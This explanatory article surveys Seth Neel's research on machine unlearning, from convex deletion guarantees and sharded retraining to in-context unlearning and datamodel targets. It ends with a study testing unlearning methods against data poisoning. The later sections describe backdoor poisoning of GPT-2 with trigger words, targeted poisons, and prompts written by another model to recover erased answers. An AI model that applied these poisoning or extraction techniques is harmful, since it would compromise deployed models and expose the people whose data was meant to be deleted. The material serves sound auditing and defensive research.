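# Seth Neel on machine unlearning and its limits for AI safety and policy

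## Seth Neel's work and the problem of deleting data from a trained model

Seth Neel is an American computer scientist who studies machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data, with less computation than retraining it would take. He is an assistant professor at Harvard Business School and, since 2025, a researcher at Google. He and various co-authors have designed unlearning algorithms and shown that other researchers' algorithms fail a test. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), he joined Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues in warning policymakers not to expect too much of the technique.

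Unlearning matters to regulators because privacy law lets people demand the deletion of their data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data needs a way to comply without discarding the model. Safety researchers also want to use unlearning to repair finished models. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025), which Neel co-wrote, mentions harmful knowledge, bias, toxicity and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) among the things a developer might want to remove. If unlearning only appears to work, the regulator has a worthless assurance and the developer may release a model that is still dangerous.

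### Why deleting the record is not enough

A firm has a table of five salaries: €30,000, €40,000, €50,000, €60,000 and €120,000. It uses a very simple model that predicts any new employee's salary as the average, €60,000. The best-paid employee asks the firm to erase her data, and the firm deletes her row. The model still predicts €60,000, because it stores the average the firm calculated earlier and no longer uses the table. Anyone who knows the other four salaries can even recover hers from the model: five times €60,000 is €300,000, and subtracting the other four salaries, which total €180,000, leaves €120,000.

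Her row is the *forget set*, the training examples whose influence the firm has to remove. The other four rows are the *retain set*. *Retraining from scratch* here means calculating the average again from the retain set alone, which gives 45. Researchers judge unlearning against retraining because a model that never used the forget set cannot be influenced by it.

The firm can remove a value from the average without looking at the other rows by multiplying 60 by five, subtracting 120 and dividing by four, which gives exactly 45. There is no comparably easy method for a neural network. Training sets millions or billions of numbers, the model's parameters, in a long series of small steps, each of which builds on the earlier ones. One example therefore influences every later step, and its effect is not confined to any single parameter. Retraining would still work, but for a large model it can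 mean repeating weeks of computation on very expensive hardware, and the firm may have to do this again as new deletion requests arrive.

A model that has forgotten an example should do about as well on it as a model retrained without it, which doesn't always mean doing badly. Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts pictures into ten classes. If the forget set is one entire class, a retrained model should fail on it. If the forget set is a random handful of pictures, a retrained model should do about as well on them as before, since it has learned from thousands of similar ones. If the forget set consists of pictures that the original model got wrong, nobody can say in advance what should happen. In the salary example, the target is 45, so a firm that forced its model's prediction down to 20 would move it further from the deleted salary but also make it wrong.

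The legal pressure came from Europe. The right to be forgotten, which a 2014 court ruling against Google made famous, is now in Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Kolpakov, in *The AI right to unlearn*, describes its deeper purpose as self-determination, a person's authority to decide when the past stops defining the present. California has a privacy law with related aims, and Canada has proposed one. Deleting someone's data from a database means finding the row and removing it, but researchers had no good answer for what deletion would mean in a trained model, and the field grew out of that problem. According to *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (2024), developers now also want to erase copyrighted, toxic and dangerous material from very large language models, sometimes with only a handful of examples of it.

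### Guarantees and tests

*Provable unlearning* comes with a mathematical guarantee that the result is close, in a stated sense, to a retrained model. Most methods for large neural networks are *heuristic*, meaning they have no such guarantee. A heuristic method might adjust the parameters until the model's behaviour on the forget set looks right, and the only way to find out whether it worked is to test the model.

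The guarantees borrow their form from *differential privacy*, a promise that the output of a computation barely depends on any one person's data. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets which differ in one person's record, and that A is a randomised procedure, for example a training algorithm. A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

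The number ε limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. The firm could get this kind of protection by adding enough random noise to its average before using it. True averages of 60 and 45 would then produce much the same range of published figures, and nobody could tell from the figure whether the fifth employee had been in the table. With only five rows, though, that much noise would also make the figure nearly useless. Noise reduces accuracy much less when the dataset is large.

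Provable unlearning uses the same kind of comparison, here between the unlearned model and a retrained one. Differential privacy already limits each person's influence, but unlearning is still useful for two reasons. Differential privacy makes predictions less accurate for everybody, whether or not anyone ever asks for deletion. Its protection also weakens for groups. If twenty people leave together, the bound for ε = 0.1 grows to e², or roughly seven, so the guarantee allows the probability of producing a given model to differ by that factor from what it would be under retraining.

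*Membership inference* is the usual test when an unlearning method comes without a guarantee. The tester guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. In the most common version, the tester looks at the model's loss on the example, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. After perfect unlearning, the tester would guess "member" as often for forgotten examples as for examples that were never in the training data. But Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a model can pass this test and still retain traces that a different test would detect. Stronger versions of membership inference also take a lot of computation, because the tester must train hundreds of comparison models.

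### Career

Neel studied mathematics at Harvard and earned his doctorate in statistics at the University of Pennsylvania with the thesis *Towards Ethical Machine Learning* (2020). The university's record of the thesis lists Aaron Roth as his adviser. A declined Wikipedia draft, *Draft:Seth Neel*, also lists Michael Kearns, which is plausible given how many papers the three wrote together. The draft gives 2021 as the year Neel joined the Harvard faculty. He also co-founded Welligence, a data company for the energy industry.

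At the business school he became principal investigator at the Trustworthy AI Lab, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Revolutionizing Data Privacy*. His own research group is called the SAFR AI Lab. In its mission statement, the group says it aims to build tools that make AI systems fairer, more transparent, more private and safer, and that theory should ground this work but not be its goal, because the group wants to release tools that affect practice in the near term.

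According to the same page, Neel joined Google Research "as of 2025" and the lab takes no new students. The January 2026 version of the poisoning paper lists both Harvard and Google as his affiliations, so he evidently still had ties to the university then. The Org's *Seth Neel* describes him as a senior research scientist at Google working on data efficiency and synthetic data, and ScholarLink's *Dr. Seth Neel* describes him as on leave from the business school. These unofficial profiles are consistent with the better evidence, but neither is reliable enough to establish his exact title.

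Almost all of Neel's work is joint. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Seth Neel*, lists one research project under his name alone, a paper on private regression. So "Neel's result" nearly always means a group's result, and the first author is often a student or postdoctoral researcher.

### Fairness that a coarse check misses

Neel's best-known early work has nothing to do with deletion. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, start from the common practice of checking a classifier for fairness one attribute at a time, first by race, say, and then by gender. Imagine 400 loan applicants, 100 in each combination, and a classifier that approves exactly the black men and the white women:

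| Approved | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The acceptance rate is 50% for each race and each gender, so the classifier passes both checks, even though it rejects every black woman and every white man. The name comes from electoral gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to favour one party.

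Checking the combinations too would help, but their number grows quickly. Eighteen protected attributes, the number in the paper's own experiment, already make 2^18 groups, or 262,144. An imperfect classifier also can't be fair to every conceivable group, because it is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a reasonably simple rule can describe. They prove that searching these groups for a violation is computationally equivalent to agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory. In agnostic learning, the goal is to find a rule that fits the data about as well as any rule of a given type, even if none fits perfectly.

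That problem is hard in the worst case, so no fast algorithm is likely to find every violation in every dataset. But people routinely solve learning problems that are hard in theory with ordinary methods such as logistic regression, and the equivalence means they can use those methods for auditing too. If the search finds a violation, anyone can verify it by counting, but a search that finds nothing proves little. Tests of heuristic unlearning have the same weakness.

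To train a fair classifier, the paper sets up a game between a Learner, which proposes classifiers, and an Auditor, which looks for the group that the current proposal treats worst. The best fair solution is the point where neither can improve. One of the paper's two algorithms provably gets near that point in a reasonable number of steps. The other runs faster but has a guarantee only in the limit. The researchers tested the faster one on data about communities and crime, where it roughly equalised false positive rates across groups while keeping useful accuracy. In 2019, the same four researchers studied how often the problem occurs in practice. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), they found that common fairness methods frequently met their targets for single attributes but still violated fairness for combinations of attributes by a substantial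 margin. IBM added the work to its AI fairness toolkit, according to Neel's website.

His other fairness papers cover different settings. With Joseph, Kearns, Morgenstern and Roth he studied contextual bandits (2018), in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among candidates and learns only how the chosen ones turned out. Their "meritocratic" definition of fairness rules out favouring a less qualified candidate over a better one. "A Convex Framework for Fair Regression", which he wrote with Berk and others in 2017, expresses unfairness as a convex penalty, so that standard methods can find the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) used explanations of a model's predictions to look for features that matter much more for one subgroup than for people in general, and treated such disparities as leads for investigating bias in the data.

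The thesis also covers privacy, and two of its questions bear on later work. The first is how to find the most private classifier that achieves a required accuracy, whereas the usual approach fixes the privacy level and accepts whatever accuracy results. The second is how to keep a rigorous privacy guarantee while relying on optimisation methods that have no guarantee of their own, which is close to the central difficulty of unlearning in neural networks. In a more theoretical paper (2020), Neel, Roth and four others gave a new analysis of why differential privacy also protects against overfitting. If no single record can change a result much, the result is more likely to hold for the population from which the records came.

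### What trained models give away

Models sometimes leak their training data, which gives people more reason to ask for deletion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report FPF July 2025 Roundtable* (2025) cites the New York Times's lawsuit over ChatGPT's output of its articles as an early example of this concern. Neel and Peter Chang reviewed research on such leaks in a survey of privacy issues in large language models (2023), which Neel describes as the first on the subject.

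Advice on how to change a model's decision can also leak information about its training data. This advice, called *algorithmic recourse*, might tell a rejected loan applicant that a slightly higher income would have led to approval. It shows how far the applicant was from the model's decision boundary, and that distance can differ between people who were in the training data and people who were not. Pawelczyk, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Neel (2023) used this distance to infer whether someone was in the training data (membership inference). The finding is awkward for regulators because a right to an explanation can conflict with a right to privacy here.

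The study that bears most directly on unlearning is *MoPe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which concerns language models and has Neel as senior author. Li, Wang and colleagues doubted that loss is a good sign of whether a text was in the training data. They proposed measuring how sharply the loss changes after a small random shift in the model's parameters. Training moves the parameters towards values that suit the training texts, so the shift should harm the model's predictions on those texts more than on others. The method requires access to the parameters, which an outsider often lacks but a developer checking its own deletions has.

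The group tried MoPe on Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, with 1,000 texts from the training data and 1,000 from outside it. One measure was how often each test ranked a random training text above a random outside text, where guessing would score 0.5. On the model with 410 million parameters, MoPe scored 0.65 and the loss test 0.51. When the group set each test to wrongly flag a quarter of the outside texts, MoPe correctly flagged 41% of the training texts and the loss test 17%, compared with 25% for guessing.

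MoPe's advantage over the loss test disappeared as the models grew. At 2.8 billion parameters MoPe scored 0.57 and the loss test 0.50, but at 6.9 and 12 billion both were barely better than chance, with the loss test slightly ahead at the largest size. The abstract's claim that MoPe is more effective across the whole range is therefore too strong. When the group allowed false alarms on only 5% of texts outside the training data, MoPe did no better than guessing for most model sizes, so it would be poor evidence that a developer had used a particular document. Li and colleagues suspect that their measurement gets noisier in larger models, and caution against concluding that larger models are more private.

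Earlier work on unlearning used a model's loss on a text to judge whether the model had forgotten it. That measure can mislead, because some training texts had an unremarkable loss but stood out clearly under MoPe. Texts from early in training also had a higher loss than recent ones, as if the model had been slowly forgetting them, but their MoPe scores showed no such pattern.

MoPe detects training texts but does not reconstruct them, although the paper sometimes presents its results as if they settled what an attacker could extract. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), a later preprint from Neel's group, covers both detecting and extracting training data in large language models. Extraction is the worse threat to a person who wants to be forgotten. An unlearning method has to withstand both, as well as tests that nobody has invented yet, and this is the main reason to want a method with a proof.

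## Four unlearning methods and what each guarantees

Proofs of this kind exist mainly for simple models. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020; published at the conference ALT in 2021) gives one for models with a convex loss, such as linear and logistic regression. Neel later helped design three methods that work on neural networks, but each has a weaker guarantee or none.

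### Gradient steps and noise

A company has trained a model and receives requests, one after another, to delete or add a data point. Let U be the model it releases after unlearning, and R the model it would have released after retraining on the same remaining data. Both are random, because both procedures add noise. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, after every request and for every set S of possible models,

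Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ and Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ are small, nobody who sees the released model can say with confidence which procedure produced it.

To delete data, the company starts from the current model and takes a fixed number of gradient steps, which are small changes to the parameters that reduce the average loss on the remaining data. Then it adds Gaussian noise to every parameter and releases the result. Retraining works the same way but takes more steps, because it starts from an arbitrary point.

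The proof uses three constants. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the loss on any one point changes as the parameters move, and the smoothness M limits how fast the slope of that loss changes. The strong convexity m is the loss's minimum upward curvature in any direction. If m is positive, there is exactly one best model. With n data points, deleting one moves the best model by at most 2L/(mn), and each gradient step multiplies the current model's distance from the best model by at most (M − m)/(M + m).

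If L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1 and n = 10,000, one deletion moves the best model by at most 0.002. Each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, so ten steps reduce it to at most about 13% of its starting value.

Error levels off over many deletions because each round of steps also shrinks the error left by earlier rounds. Suppose the company starts at the best model. The first deletion puts it at most 0.002 away, and ten steps reduce this to 0.00027. The second deletion adds another 0.002, and ten steps reduce the total to 0.00030. After the third deletion, the total is 0.00031 and stays there however many requests follow. The paper's bound is twice as large because it allows the dataset to shrink to half its original size.

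The noise has to hide this small gap. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem sets the noise's standard deviation at about 0.006 per parameter. In a model with 100 parameters, that moves the released model by about 0.06 in total, thirty times as far as the deletion moved the best model. Taking twenty steps instead of ten would cut the noise more than eightfold, so the company can improve accuracy by using more computation. The saving over retraining is modest. If no two permitted models are more than 2 apart, the theorem sets the initial training at 45 steps and a deletion at ten, and every step still goes through all the remaining data.

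In this version, the company keeps the model from before it added the noise and starts the next round from there. The guarantee therefore covers only what the company releases, and a hacker who stole the stored model might find traces of deleted data in it. Neel and colleagues also analyse a stricter version, called *perfect* unlearning, in which the company keeps only the noisy model and everything it stores meets the guarantee. Each round then starts further from the best model and needs more steps. In the example with 100 parameters, the theorem requires about 50 steps by the thousandth deletion, though the company can add much less noise at the end.

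The noise also protects against someone who sees the model both before and after a deletion. In the salary example, anyone who knew the number of employees and saw both averages could calculate the deleted salary. Making the model similar to a retrained one doesn't prevent this, since retraining would also reveal the salary. In *Descent-to-Delete*, the models released before and after the deletion are differentially private when taken together.

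The guarantee depends on the loss being convex, and a neural network's loss is not. It has many valleys, and retraining may end in a different one from the current model. Nothing then limits how far a single deletion moves the result, so the company cannot know how much noise would hide the difference. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the company can make it strongly convex by adding a penalty on large parameters. This makes the model less accurate, and the proof then covers only the version of the method that keeps the stored model secret.

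### Deletions that respond to the model

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021), which Neel co-wrote, starts from SISA, a method that works with any kind of model. The developer splits the data at random into parts called shards, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a point, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The result has exactly the same distribution as full retraining, as long as the deletion requests don't depend on the random split. But people may ask for deletion because of what a model revealed about them, which can depend on the split.

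Suppose a dataset contains 900 examples, each appearing twice, and the developer splits the 1,800 rows at random into three shards. Each model is a lookup table that gives the right label for examples in its own shard and a blank for all others. The majority vote is right whenever an example's two copies landed in different shards, which happens for about 600 examples. Now everyone whose example the system gets right asks for deletion. The remaining examples, about 300, each have both copies in one shard, so two of the three models return a blank and the system gets them all wrong. Full retraining would shuffle the rows again and get about 200 right, so the unlearned system is easy to tell apart from a retrained one.

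The repair applies differential privacy to the random split rather than to the personal data. The developer adds noise to the votes so that the published predictions, and any requests based on them, barely depend on which row went to which shard. Gupta and colleagues prove that a guarantee for independent requests carries over, in a weaker form, to requests that respond to the model. The weaker guarantee prevents any outcome from being much more likely after unlearning than after retraining, but allows the reverse. It also has a third parameter, γ, for the chance that the sequence of requests is one where the guarantee fails. Every noisy prediction uses up some of the privacy budget, and the developer has to retrain everything once it runs out.

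The group tested SISA itself by training neural networks on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), with two or six shards, and making the individual models public. Because networks tend to be overconfident about their own training data, the group guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it. It then deleted the images that seemed to belong to the first half of the shards. Under full retraining, the models from those shards would be the less accurate ones half of the time. With SISA, the proportion was clearly different from half. Adding modest noise during training made it statistically indistinguishable from half but reduced accuracy slightly.

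That noise was far too weak for the theorem to apply, and Gupta and colleagues say their constants give no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. So the experiment shows that a little noise stops one attack, while the proof covers all attacks but requires an impractical amount of noise. The basic algorithm in *Descent-to-Delete* doesn't need the repair because it draws fresh noise after each request. A variant in the same paper that splits the data among several models lacks this protection.

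Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, object that even a perfect imitation of retraining can fail to protect a deleted person. In their example, the model is the sum of its data, which are either −2, −1 and 2 or −2, 1 and 2. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number deletes it, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. In the first case the sum is −1, so −2 and −1 are deleted and the new sum is 2. In the second case the sum is 1, so 1 and 2 are deleted and the new sum is −2. Someone who sees only the new sum can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1, because other people's decisions to delete depended on it. They also object that an algorithm with secret stored models could leak a little about a deleted record with each release, staying within the guarantee every time, until it had revealed all of it.

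These are objections to the definitions. Chourasia and Shah prove that some algorithms can satisfy the definitions and still leak, but they do not break either of the algorithms Neel worked on. They do say that neither can be trusted because both rely on stored state. For *Descent-to-Delete*, only the version with a secret model relies on stored state, and their own comparison table lists the other version as not needing it. Their criticism also seems too strong for the shard method, because its guarantee covers all the stored models as well as their votes, and the developer removes a deleted row from every shard that contained it.

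The first objection applies to Gupta and colleagues' definition, because it uses differential privacy to protect the random split, not the people in the data. It applies less to *Descent-to-Delete*, whose noise also limits what a released model reveals about any individual. Chourasia and Shah prove that this kind of privacy, together with a deletion guarantee for independent requests, is enough, although the protection weakens with each release that the people making requests have seen. Their recommended algorithm is a form of *Descent-to-Delete* that adds noise at every gradient step. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) also proposes a stronger definition, which requires the stored state to reveal almost nothing about past requests beyond what the current data reveals. This definition implies Gupta and colleagues' guarantee, but not the reverse.

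### Unlearning in the prompt

All of this assumes that whoever does the unlearning can change the parameters. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju's *In-Context Unlearning* (2023), which appeared at ICML 2024, is for someone who can only send queries to a language model. Their test task was to label reviews as positive or negative. Every query begins with the review to be forgotten, carrying the wrong label, and continues with other reviews that carry the right ones. A prompt might look like this:

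| Part of the prompt | Text | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Review to forget | The soup was cold and the waiter was rude. | Positive (wrong) |
| Other review | A lovely evening from start to finish. | Positive (right) |
| Other review | We waited an hour for the bill. | Negative (right) |
| Review to classify | The dessert alone is worth the trip. | Blank, for the model to fill in |

The wrong label is meant to cancel the extra confidence that training gave the model about the forgotten review, and the right labels keep the model accurate on everything else. The effect lasts only for that one query, because the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

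The researchers tried this on Bloom, a family of open language models, using reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the film review collection SST-2. Judged by membership inference, the method did about as well as methods that change the model's parameters, and sometimes better. But it offers no guarantee, and the prompt can hold only a limited amount of the material to be forgotten. The provider also has to keep the text it promised to delete so that it can put it in the prompt, which seems to conflict with the purpose of an erasure request.

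A later comparison, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), was much less favourable. Microsoft Research summarised it in a blog post of 30 November 2026, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors. Among these methods, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO train the model away from its original answers, and RMU disrupts its internal representations of the forgotten material. SPUL, like in-context unlearning, leaves the parameters unchanged, but it adds a learned string of numbers to the prompt.

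Their main measure, Forget Quality, compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model trained without them. Higher is better. For the four methods that change the parameters, they also had another language model write and refine prompts designed to recover the forgotten answers:

| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
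|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

In-context unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge. Its utility score stayed at 0.445, compared with roughly 0.48 to 0.53 for the methods that change the parameters. But it barely imitated retraining once there were ten authors to forget, so Ayush Gupta and colleagues left it out of the recovery tests, and the recovery rates don't apply to it.

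The comparison puts in-context unlearning at a slight disadvantage. The method's original tests used reviews, which have a label to flip, but here it had to supply a wrong answer to an open question. Forget Quality is also the p-value of a statistical test, so the same mismatch gives a lower score with more questions. That may explain part of the fall from 0.405 to 0.006, but three other methods stayed above 0.9 on the same questions.

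The recovery rates probably overstate how much the other models remembered. A language model judged whether each answer leaked information, and its judgments matched a human check in only seven of ten cases. Some answers are also easy to guess. The paper's featured example is an author named Al-Kuwaiti who was born in Kuwait City. Even so, unlearning lowered the recovery rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points, which is a poor result for methods that scored nearly perfectly on the ordinary test.

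### Predicting the retrained model

Many methods for neural networks raise the loss on the forget set while trying to preserve performance on the retain set. It is hard to know when to stop, because the right loss differs from picture to picture and the developer doesn't know it without retraining. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem and address it by predicting the targets. Neel is the last author of the paper, which appeared at ICLR 2025 under the title "Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching".

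The predictions come from a *datamodel*, a simple model that predicts how a network's output on one picture would change if its training set were different. To build it, the developer trains many networks on random halves of the training data and records their outputs on that picture. A linear regression then gives every training example a weight, roughly how much its presence adds to the output. To predict the output after retraining, the developer subtracts the weights of the forgotten examples from the current output. If a network gives a picture of a dog a score of 4.0 for "dog", and the forget set contains three similar pictures with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the target is 3.0.

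The developer then fine-tunes the network on the whole forget set and a small sample of the retain set until its outputs match the targets. The method needs the parameters, the training data and the datamodels. Each datamodel's weights for other examples matter because similar pictures reinforce each other. When the group used only each picture's influence on itself, the predictions stayed accurate for random forget sets but got worse for the more realistic case of groups of similar pictures.

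Georgiev and colleagues measured how well unlearning worked by comparing 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones. For each picture, they recorded every network's margin, which measures how strongly it prefers the right class, and calculated the KL divergence between the two groups' distributions of margins. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. This test catches a failure that membership inference can miss. A network that guesses at random would pass a membership test because it treats forgotten and unseen pictures alike, but its margins would be very different from those of a retrained network.

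The group tested the method on CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a subset of the image collection ImageNet. Fine-tuning toward the true outputs of a retrained network came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues report that predicted outputs worked nearly as well as true ones, while older methods often did worse overall than leaving the network unchanged. The largest remaining errors were on some images in the retain set, possibly because fine-tuning undid some of the original overfitting.

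Knowing the targets helps even where the older approach provably works. The paper analyses ridge regression, a strongly convex problem in which ordinary gradient steps on the retain set eventually reach the retrained model. When each step uses randomly chosen examples, training to match the retrained model's outputs closes the gap to that model exponentially fast, while the squared error of ordinary training shrinks no faster than 1/t² after t steps. The retrained model fits its own outputs perfectly, so once training reaches it, no example moves the parameters away. Ordinary training never settles this way because ridge regression also penalises large parameters, and at every step this penalty weakens the model's fit to the examples left out of that step.

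The headline savings leave out the computation needed to build the datamodels. The main experiments used 20,000 extra networks, although 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. Since each trains on half the data, 1,000 of them take about as much computation as 500 full retrainings, and a developer would need more than 500 deletion requests before the method saved any computation overall. The group tested only single requests and warns that many successive updates might make the datamodels inaccurate, so it is unclear whether they would last that long. A faster approximation called TRAK needed about a thousandth of the computation and still beat the older methods, though it did worse than the full datamodels.

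Few organisations have the resources to compute datamodels at this scale, so others may have to take the results on trust. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), which Neel co-wrote, describes a protocol for checking these results. The number of models the checker must retrain does not grow with the size of the dataset. The unlearning method is harder to apply to language models because it needs predictions for every class. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, while the image classifiers in these experiments had at most seventeen classes.

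## The test with poisoned training data

A developer without enough compute for datamodels can use heuristic methods that need less, most of which had done well on the usual membership tests. Pawelczyk and colleagues (ICLR 2025) gave eight of them a harder test based on *data poisoning*, altering a small part of the training data so that the trained model misbehaves or carries a hidden trace. They poisoned some data, trained a model on it, and specified exactly which examples each method should remove. Then they checked whether the poison's effects were gone, as they would be after retraining without those examples.

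The test is generous in one respect, because a real developer seldom finds every poisoned example.

### Four poisons and eight methods

The group used four kinds of poison. Targeted poison makes an image classifier mislabel one particular picture without changing its other behaviour. Backdoor poison makes a language model give a wrong answer whenever a trigger word appears. Indiscriminate poison lowers overall accuracy. Gaussian poison does no noticeable harm. The researchers add random noise to some training examples and later look for traces of it in the model.

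They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10. They also trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 355 million parameters to label 25,000 film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. In the main tests, they poisoned 1.5% of the data, or 750 pictures in CIFAR-10. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the original training computation. For ResNet-18, that meant at most ten epochs (passes through the data), compared with 100 in the original training.

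| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the retain set |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise at every step |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set |
| SCRUB | Pushes outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set |
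| CFk | Continues training only the last few layers, on the retain set |
| EUk | Resets the last few layers and trains them again on the retain set |
| SSD | Shrinks parameters that matter far more to the forget set than to the rest of the data |

Gradient descent is a plain version of the algorithm in *Descent-to-Delete*, so Neel was partly testing a method similar to his own, but outside the convex setting where his method's guarantee holds.

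### Damage that shows and damage that doesn't

With indiscriminate poison, accuracy on new pictures shows directly how much damage is left. These are the results for 750 poisoned pictures after ten epochs of unlearning:

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no unlearning | 81.67% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% |
| Gradient descent | 87.71% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% |
| CFk | 71.20% |
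| EUk | 49.90% |

Gradient descent recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy. It recovered an even larger share against 1,250 poisoned pictures, raising accuracy from 69.62% to 86.69%. SCRUB recovered about half of the loss in the smaller case, so the paper's remark that it "completely fails" against this poison is too harsh. CFk and EUk lowered accuracy further, perhaps because they don't change the earlier layers, which the poison had already affected. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing.

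These poisons were unusually strong because the group put no limit on how far a poisoned picture could differ from the original, and it concedes that such an attack may not be realistic. The comparison with retraining is also less favourable to unlearning than it looks. The paper lists the retrained model's accuracy by number of epochs, from 87.04% after two to 89.24% after ten. If those are epochs of retraining from scratch, retraining beat every unlearning method given the same number of epochs.

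Gradient descent usually failed to remove targeted and Gaussian poison, though test accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model. A developer who checked only accuracy would think the model was repaired. Gradient ascent removed some of both poisons from ResNet-18 but lowered its accuracy by far more than ten points. No method matched retraining across all the poisons. The evidence on targeted poison in images is weaker than the rest because about 71% of those attacks failed before any unlearning, leaving nothing to remove.

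### Looking for the noise

For the Gaussian test, the auditor keeps a record of the noise added to each picture. After unlearning, the auditor takes the clean version of the picture and computes the model's input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest. The score for that picture is

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (σ‖g‖),

where g is the gradient, ξ is the noise and σ is the noise's standard deviation. If the model has no trace of the noise, g and ξ are unrelated, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a trace remains, the mean moves away from 0.

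Suppose the mean moves to 0.3. An auditor who accepts a 1% false-positive rate flags every score above 2.33. That threshold is 2.03 standard deviations above the new mean, so the auditor correctly flags about 2.1% of the forgotten pictures. Out of 1,000, that is 21 pictures instead of the 10 expected by chance.

The trace in any one picture is therefore tiny. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a score of 0.3 means that the cosine between noise and gradient is only about 0.005, where 1 means they point the same way. But the average over 750 pictures has a standard error of only about 0.04, so a mean of 0.3 is roughly eight standard errors from zero. The auditor can be almost certain that unlearning was incomplete and still have little idea whether a given picture was in the training data. The test therefore gives much better evidence against a method than of harm to a particular person,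 although a different attack might extract more.

In one run on ResNet-18, noisy gradient descent reduced the shift from 0.346 to 0.234, about a third, and other runs did better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the auditor detected 2.8% of poisoned pictures both before unlearning and after gradient descent, but 2.0%, 1.7% and 1.5% after six, eight and ten epochs of noisy gradient descent. Perfect unlearning would give 1%. The noisy method was therefore still improving when it reached the compute cap, and more compute might have helped, though accuracy was already falling. EUk did not improve with more epochs.

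On GPT-2, the poison had little detectable effect even before unlearning. With 1.5% of the reviews poisoned and a 10% false-positive rate, the auditor detected 11.9% of the poisoned reviews both before unlearning and after gradient descent. With 2.5% poisoned, it detected 14.3% before unlearning. Noisy gradient descent lowered that to 11%, but it left the model with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a retrained model.

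Most of these methods had passed standard membership inference tests because those tests could hardly detect the training data even before unlearning. At a 1% false-positive rate, they identified only about 1% of the original ResNet-18's training pictures, so a method that did nothing would have passed too. A good classifier has a low loss on many pictures it has never seen, so low loss is weak evidence that a picture was in the training data. The added noise is a random pattern unrelated to how easy a picture is to classify, and the auditor knows it exactly. The Gaussian test also needs only one trained model and about half a minute of computation on ResNet-18. However, the auditor has to add the noise before training, so the test can rate an unlearning method but cannot establish whether a company deleted an ordinary customer's data.

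### Why the methods fail

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples may move the model further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They tested this with logistic regression on ResNet-18 image features, where the loss is convex and there is a single best model to compare with. Removing targeted or indiscriminate poison moved the best model much further than removing the same number of random clean examples.

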